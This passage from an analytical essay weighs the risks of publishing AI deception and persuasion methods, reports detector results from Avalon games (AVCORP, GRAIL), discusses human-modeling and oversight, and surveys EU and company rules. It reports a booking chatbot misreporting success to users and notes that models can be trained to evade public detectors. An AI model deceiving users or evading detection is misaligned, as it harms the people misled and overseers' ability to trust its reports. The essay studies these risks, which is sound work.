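Detailed training methods are harder to reinvent. Rewarding a model for guessing what its target knows is a simple idea too, but the details matter. Xiao and colleagues, for example, found that extra training made their agent worse at deception. Working code and tested settings spare an imitator that trial and error.

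The risk of publishing these methods depends on how much publication adds, so the fact that models already deceive without them doesn't settle much. ToM-SB offers little to a scammer who tells everyone the same lie, but much more to someone whose lie has to fit what the target knows, such as a person trying to fool a receptionist who knows half the staff.

The attacker also has to be able to use the method on people, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ReCon's players speak too formally to pass for human. When they told the good side's agents to talk more like people, the win rate fell from 83.3% to 77.8%, and it fell to 70.0% when the agents also had to think like people. With so few games, those drops amount to one or two extra losses. But an attacker who took the prompts from the appendix would still have to rewrite them.

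Shevlane and Dafoe give more reason to doubt the premise about defenders than any other. They argue that AI researchers borrowed their optimism about openness from computer security, where publishing a flaw often leads to a fix. A software company can send one patch to millions of machines, but there is no such fix for people's willingness to believe a confident answer. Teaching people to be suspicious also has drawbacks, since the overmentalizing receivers lost money by rejecting sincere offers. Automatic detection is the nearest thing to a patch, so the premise depends heavily on how well detectors work.

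### AVCORP: training a model to suspect the right players

Saad and colleagues built AVCORP to teach a small model what a good investigator writes down after each round. For each player, the investigator argues both that the player is good and that the player is evil, then assigns a level of suspicion from minimal to extreme. It also notes what the player believes. If the player is under strong suspicion, it adds a second-order note about what that player believes about others' views, such as a saboteur's hope that confusion will delay an accusation. Limiting these notes to strong suspects is a sensible precaution against seeing plots in innocent remarks.

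The language models that wrote the dialogue drew on 37 tactics, from "evidence sharing" to "gaslighting", and performed them at three levels of skill.

Qwen3-8B, the model being trained, first learned to imitate reference notes from 225 games. It then trained with rewards for naming the evil players and keeping its notes in order. A revised set of rewards also favored suspecting evil players more than good ones. One version of the detector wrote only the investigator's notes, and another also had to name each speaker's tactic.

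The table gives the share of games in which each detector named exactly the two evil players at the end. The human games come from an older collection, in which six people played with special roles such as Merlin. The last column gives the F1 score for the detector's guesses in all 82 rounds of those games. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is lower when the detector misses evil players or accuses good ones.

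| Detector | 25 held-out AVCORP games | 20 human games | Human games, F1 by round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes only, untrained | 24% | 40% | 0.46 |
| Notes only, original rewards | 33% | 30% | 0.57 |
| Notes only, revised rewards | 64% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Notes and tactics, untrained | 48% | 20% | 0.43 |
| Notes and tactics, original rewards | 48% | 20% | 0.55 |
| Notes and tactics, revised rewards | 72% | 35% | 0.58 |

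The best detector solved 18 of the 25 held-out games (72%), as many as Claude Opus 5.5. That result comes from a single training run, and its 95% interval runs from 52% to 86%. The improvement from 24% to 64% is more reliable because it averages three runs, which all ended between 60% and 68%. The improvement depended on the choice of rewards. With the original set of rewards, practice slightly lowered the share of games solved compared with imitation alone.

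On human games, training improved the detectors' running guesses but did not reliably improve their final verdicts. The detector that wrote only notes got 40% of its verdicts right both before and after training with the revised rewards. Random guessing would get 10% right, so the verdicts have some value, but a player who relied on them would usually accuse someone innocent or miss a culprit.

The detector's training may be part of the problem. The training prompts included the correct notes from earlier rounds, and copying the previous round's reference answer would solve 18 of the 25 held-out games. In the test, the detector had only its own earlier notes, so a bad guess in the first round could mislead it later.

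### GRAIL: keeping the suspicions outside the language model

Rahimirad and colleagues moved the task of tracking which players might be evil out of the language model. In their example, two of five players are evil. Alice and Bob's quest fails, and so does Carol and Dave's. Each pair must contain one evil player, so Eve is innocent and the others each have a 50% chance of being evil. Versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters failed to work out that Eve was innocent.

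GRAIL leaves this reasoning to a factor graph, a network that links uncertain quantities by rules and probabilities. One rule excludes any assignment of roles that doesn't have exactly two evil players. A small neural network, trained on more than 100,000 online games without their chat, estimates how likely each player is to be evil given the teams, votes and quest results. The language model reads the chat and reports only whether suspicion of player *j* should be higher, lower or unchanged. The program turns this into a starting probability:

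*p*(*j* is evil) = 0.5 + β if higher, 0.5 − β if lower, and 0.5 if unchanged.

The weight β starts close to zero and grows during the game. Suppose it is 0.1, exactly one of Alice and Bob is evil, and Alice's messages sound suspicious. Counting only the rules and the chat, Alice's probability of being evil rises from 50% to 60% and Bob's falls to 40%. GRAIL then approves a team only if every member is more likely good than evil.

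Good teams of four GRAIL players won 45% of 20 games against evil teams that used ReCon, compared with 35% for good teams running on DeepSeek-R1 and 15% for good teams using ReCon. Across all opponents, including one that played at random, GRAIL won 75% and DeepSeek-R1 won 71%. That four-point difference could easily be chance, but GRAIL wrote less than a tenth as much text as DeepSeek-R1, which matters for running a detector during a live conversation.

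Rahimirad and colleagues also tested GRAIL with human players. In each game, three AI agents and one person played the good side against two human saboteurs, and none of the people knew that AI agents were playing. The good side won 10 of 15 games with GRAIL and 4 of 15 with o4-mini (*p* = 0.054). GRAIL's confidence in its suspicions was lower than against AI opponents, which suggests that the people hid their roles better.

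Both detectors benefit from evidence that a real target rarely has. Someone talking to a fraudulent financial adviser has mostly the chat to go on, while an Avalon player also knows how many liars there are and sees a public record of teams, votes and failed quests. GRAIL won 75% of its games with a small Llama model even when it didn't use the chat to judge whom to suspect, so most of its strength against AI opponents came from the record of what players did.

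The defense also helps little unless more than one agent uses it. When Rahimirad and colleagues replaced one of four ReCon players on the good side with GRAIL, the team's win rate rose only from 20% to 23%. It reached 43% with two GRAIL players and 65% with three. GRAIL often fails to explain its suspicions persuasively, so a lone GRAIL player may be right and still lose the vote.

Detection research can also help deceivers. Saad and colleagues argue that their release is safe because every set of notes is written from the investigator's side, but they acknowledge that a model could learn to imitate the 4,000 labeled utterances, which include skilled lies. A model can also train against a public detector to learn to avoid detection. Rahimirad and colleagues plan to give GRAIL second-order beliefs so that it can both detect and generate deception.

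On this evidence, the case for publishing prompts is good, because a determined person could write similar ones in an afternoon. The case is weaker for training recipes, and weakest for the weights of a model trained to persuade, because other researchers can check most of the findings without those weights. Releasing a detector's weights seems worth the risk, though the benefit outside games is still unproven.

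### Should AI systems model people at all?

Withholding a method does not affect AI systems that model their users in ordinary use. Scott Garrabrant and Ramana Kumar argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) that researchers should put more effort into building advanced AI without models of people. They meant artificial general intelligence, systems that can do most kinds of intellectual work, but parts of their argument apply to today's assistants.

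Their main concern is that a system with a good model of people is harder to check. They imagine an AI that designs a city's transit system. Engineers approve the design because it looks good. If the AI knows only about transit, their approval is strong evidence that the design is good. If it also knows what engineers tend to approve of and overlook, it may have found a design that merely looks good.

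Bayes' rule shows how much this can matter. Let *q* be the share of candidate designs that are good, suppose all of those look good, and let *s* be the share of bad designs that look good too. Then

*P*(good | looks good) = *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*s*).

If half of the candidates are good and 5% of the bad ones pass inspection, an approved design is good 95% of the time. If knowledge of the inspectors raises the share of bad ones that pass to 50%, an approved design is good only 67% of the time, even though the inspectors are as careful as before. The booking chatbot that learned to report success to users who couldn't see the error is a small example of the same failure.

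Garrabrant and Kumar also argue that modeling people is close to manipulating them, so a bug or a badly chosen goal could turn one into the other. The ToM-SB agents trained only for accuracy give this some support, although they were told to mislead. But the car negotiators failed to profit from what they knew, which suggests that modeling people can be far from manipulating them.

The similarity between modeling users to help them and modeling them to manipulate them may matter more for oversight than for accidents. An assistant helping a confused taxpayer and one steering him toward a bad loan both represent what he believes and how he will react, so someone inspecting their internals would find similar contents in each. A system for proving theorems has little reason to represent anyone's beliefs, so finding such a model there would be a warning sign.

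One objection is that a useful assistant needs a model of its user, and Garrabrant and Kumar concede much of this. People specify their wishes badly, so a system has to work out what they meant, and even an abstract puzzle reveals something about its designer. *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (Street, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks for help filing a tax return. The user may want an adviser, a guide to the form or an explanation of how taxes work, and the assistant can only tell which by guessing the user's intentions. A model of the user also lets an assistant fit its explanations to what the person already understands.

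Human oversight also makes it harder to keep a system from modeling people. A system graded only on its results may learn little about its graders, at least when the task is something like physics. Grading its reasoning as well, which is often how people hope to catch misbehavior, teaches it what graders like to read. A developer who wants a system with no model of people therefore gives up one of the main tools for keeping it honest.

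For chatbots, the choice has largely been made, since they were trained on an enormous amount of human writing. The advice is still practical for narrower systems. For example, a theorem prover doesn't need information about its readers if a computer can check its proofs. For assistants, the advice would mean keeping less information about users and using it for fewer purposes.

### Safeguards for user models

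Many assistants already show users part of what they store. ChatGPT, for example, lets people read and delete its saved memories. But a language model also makes internal estimates about the user that aren't saved as text. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), by Yida Chen and colleagues, describes a prototype that reads a chatbot's internal estimates of the user's age, gender, education and social class, displays them during the conversation and lets the user change them. Users who tried it generally liked seeing the estimates, and some noticed biased answers they might otherwise have missed.

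If an AI system shows a user its model of them, the user can check whether the model is accurate but can't tell how the system uses it. For example, a note that the user is lonely could lead a chatbot to suggest calling a friend, or to make itself harder to leave.

Limits on use address that problem more directly. A developer could have an assistant choose its recommendation before it sees the user's profile, and use the profile only to explain the recommendation. A nurse and a plumber would get the same advice about a drug in different words. This is too strict when the profile contains an allergy or a budget, so a workable rule would distinguish facts that users supply for a purpose from weaknesses that the system infers. Such limits are easier to enforce if the user model sits in a separate program, as GRAIL's suspicions do, because the developer can withhold particular entries. Withholding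 them won't stop a language model from inferring from the conversation itself that a user is lonely.

Street also discusses simple mistakes. An assistant might take a complaint about a boss as a request to send a resignation letter, or admiration for an expensive car as an order to buy it. Asking before acting on an inferred wish would prevent both, though the user would have to answer an extra question. Street also cites evidence that models give less accurate answers to users who seem less able to judge the answers' accuracy. Developers can test for this by posing as different users, asking the same factual questions, and comparing the accuracy of the answers.

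Developers should also test a model with scaffolds attached before they release it, because a test of the bare model may miss abilities that a published prompt can elicit. Testing with prompts may still miss some abilities, since ToMAP and the ToM-SB defenders improved mainly through training. If the developer plans to release the weights, the test should therefore include a round of fine-tuning.

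ToM-SB suggests one more test condition, in which the developer gives the model a correct account of its target's beliefs. This takes almost no extra work, and the result would help the developer estimate how dangerous the model could become if somebody built a better scaffold.

### What the rules cover

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited selling, deploying or using an AI system that relies on subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. The ban applies whether distorting people's behavior is the system's objective or only its effect. Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

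This prohibition would cover using ReCon's prompts to talk a pensioner out of her savings, but it doesn't cover printing them in an appendix, because a prompt is text and not an AI system. It's less clear whether it covers releasing a model trained to persuade that anyone can download. The Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't extend to prohibited practices, but a separate exemption protects systems that people develop and use solely for scientific research.

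The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that companies sign to show they meet the AI Act's requirements for such models. Its safety chapter applies only to the most capable models and lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. It defines harmful manipulation as distorting the beliefs or behavior of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting. Under the code, evaluators should also use scaffolding, prompts and fine-tuning to draw out a model's abilities as fully as a realistic misuser could. This gives evaluators a reason to try a scaffold like ReCon on the next large model, but the code places no duty on the researchers who created it.

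Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets a threshold for models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, in ways likely to cause severe harm. A model that reaches the threshold gets further safety review, but the framework applies only to the company's own models.

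OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion in April 2025 from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks before release. The company said it would handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. Those measures can affect someone who runs a published scaffold on OpenAI's service, if the company notices, but not someone who runs it on downloaded weights.

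None of the four restricts publishing a scaffold, and most do not cover a small persuader trained from public code. A model the size of ToMAP's takes far less computing power to train than the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and it does not belong to a company with a framework. Article 5 and ordinary laws against fraud would apply once somebody in the EU used it to cause serious harm.
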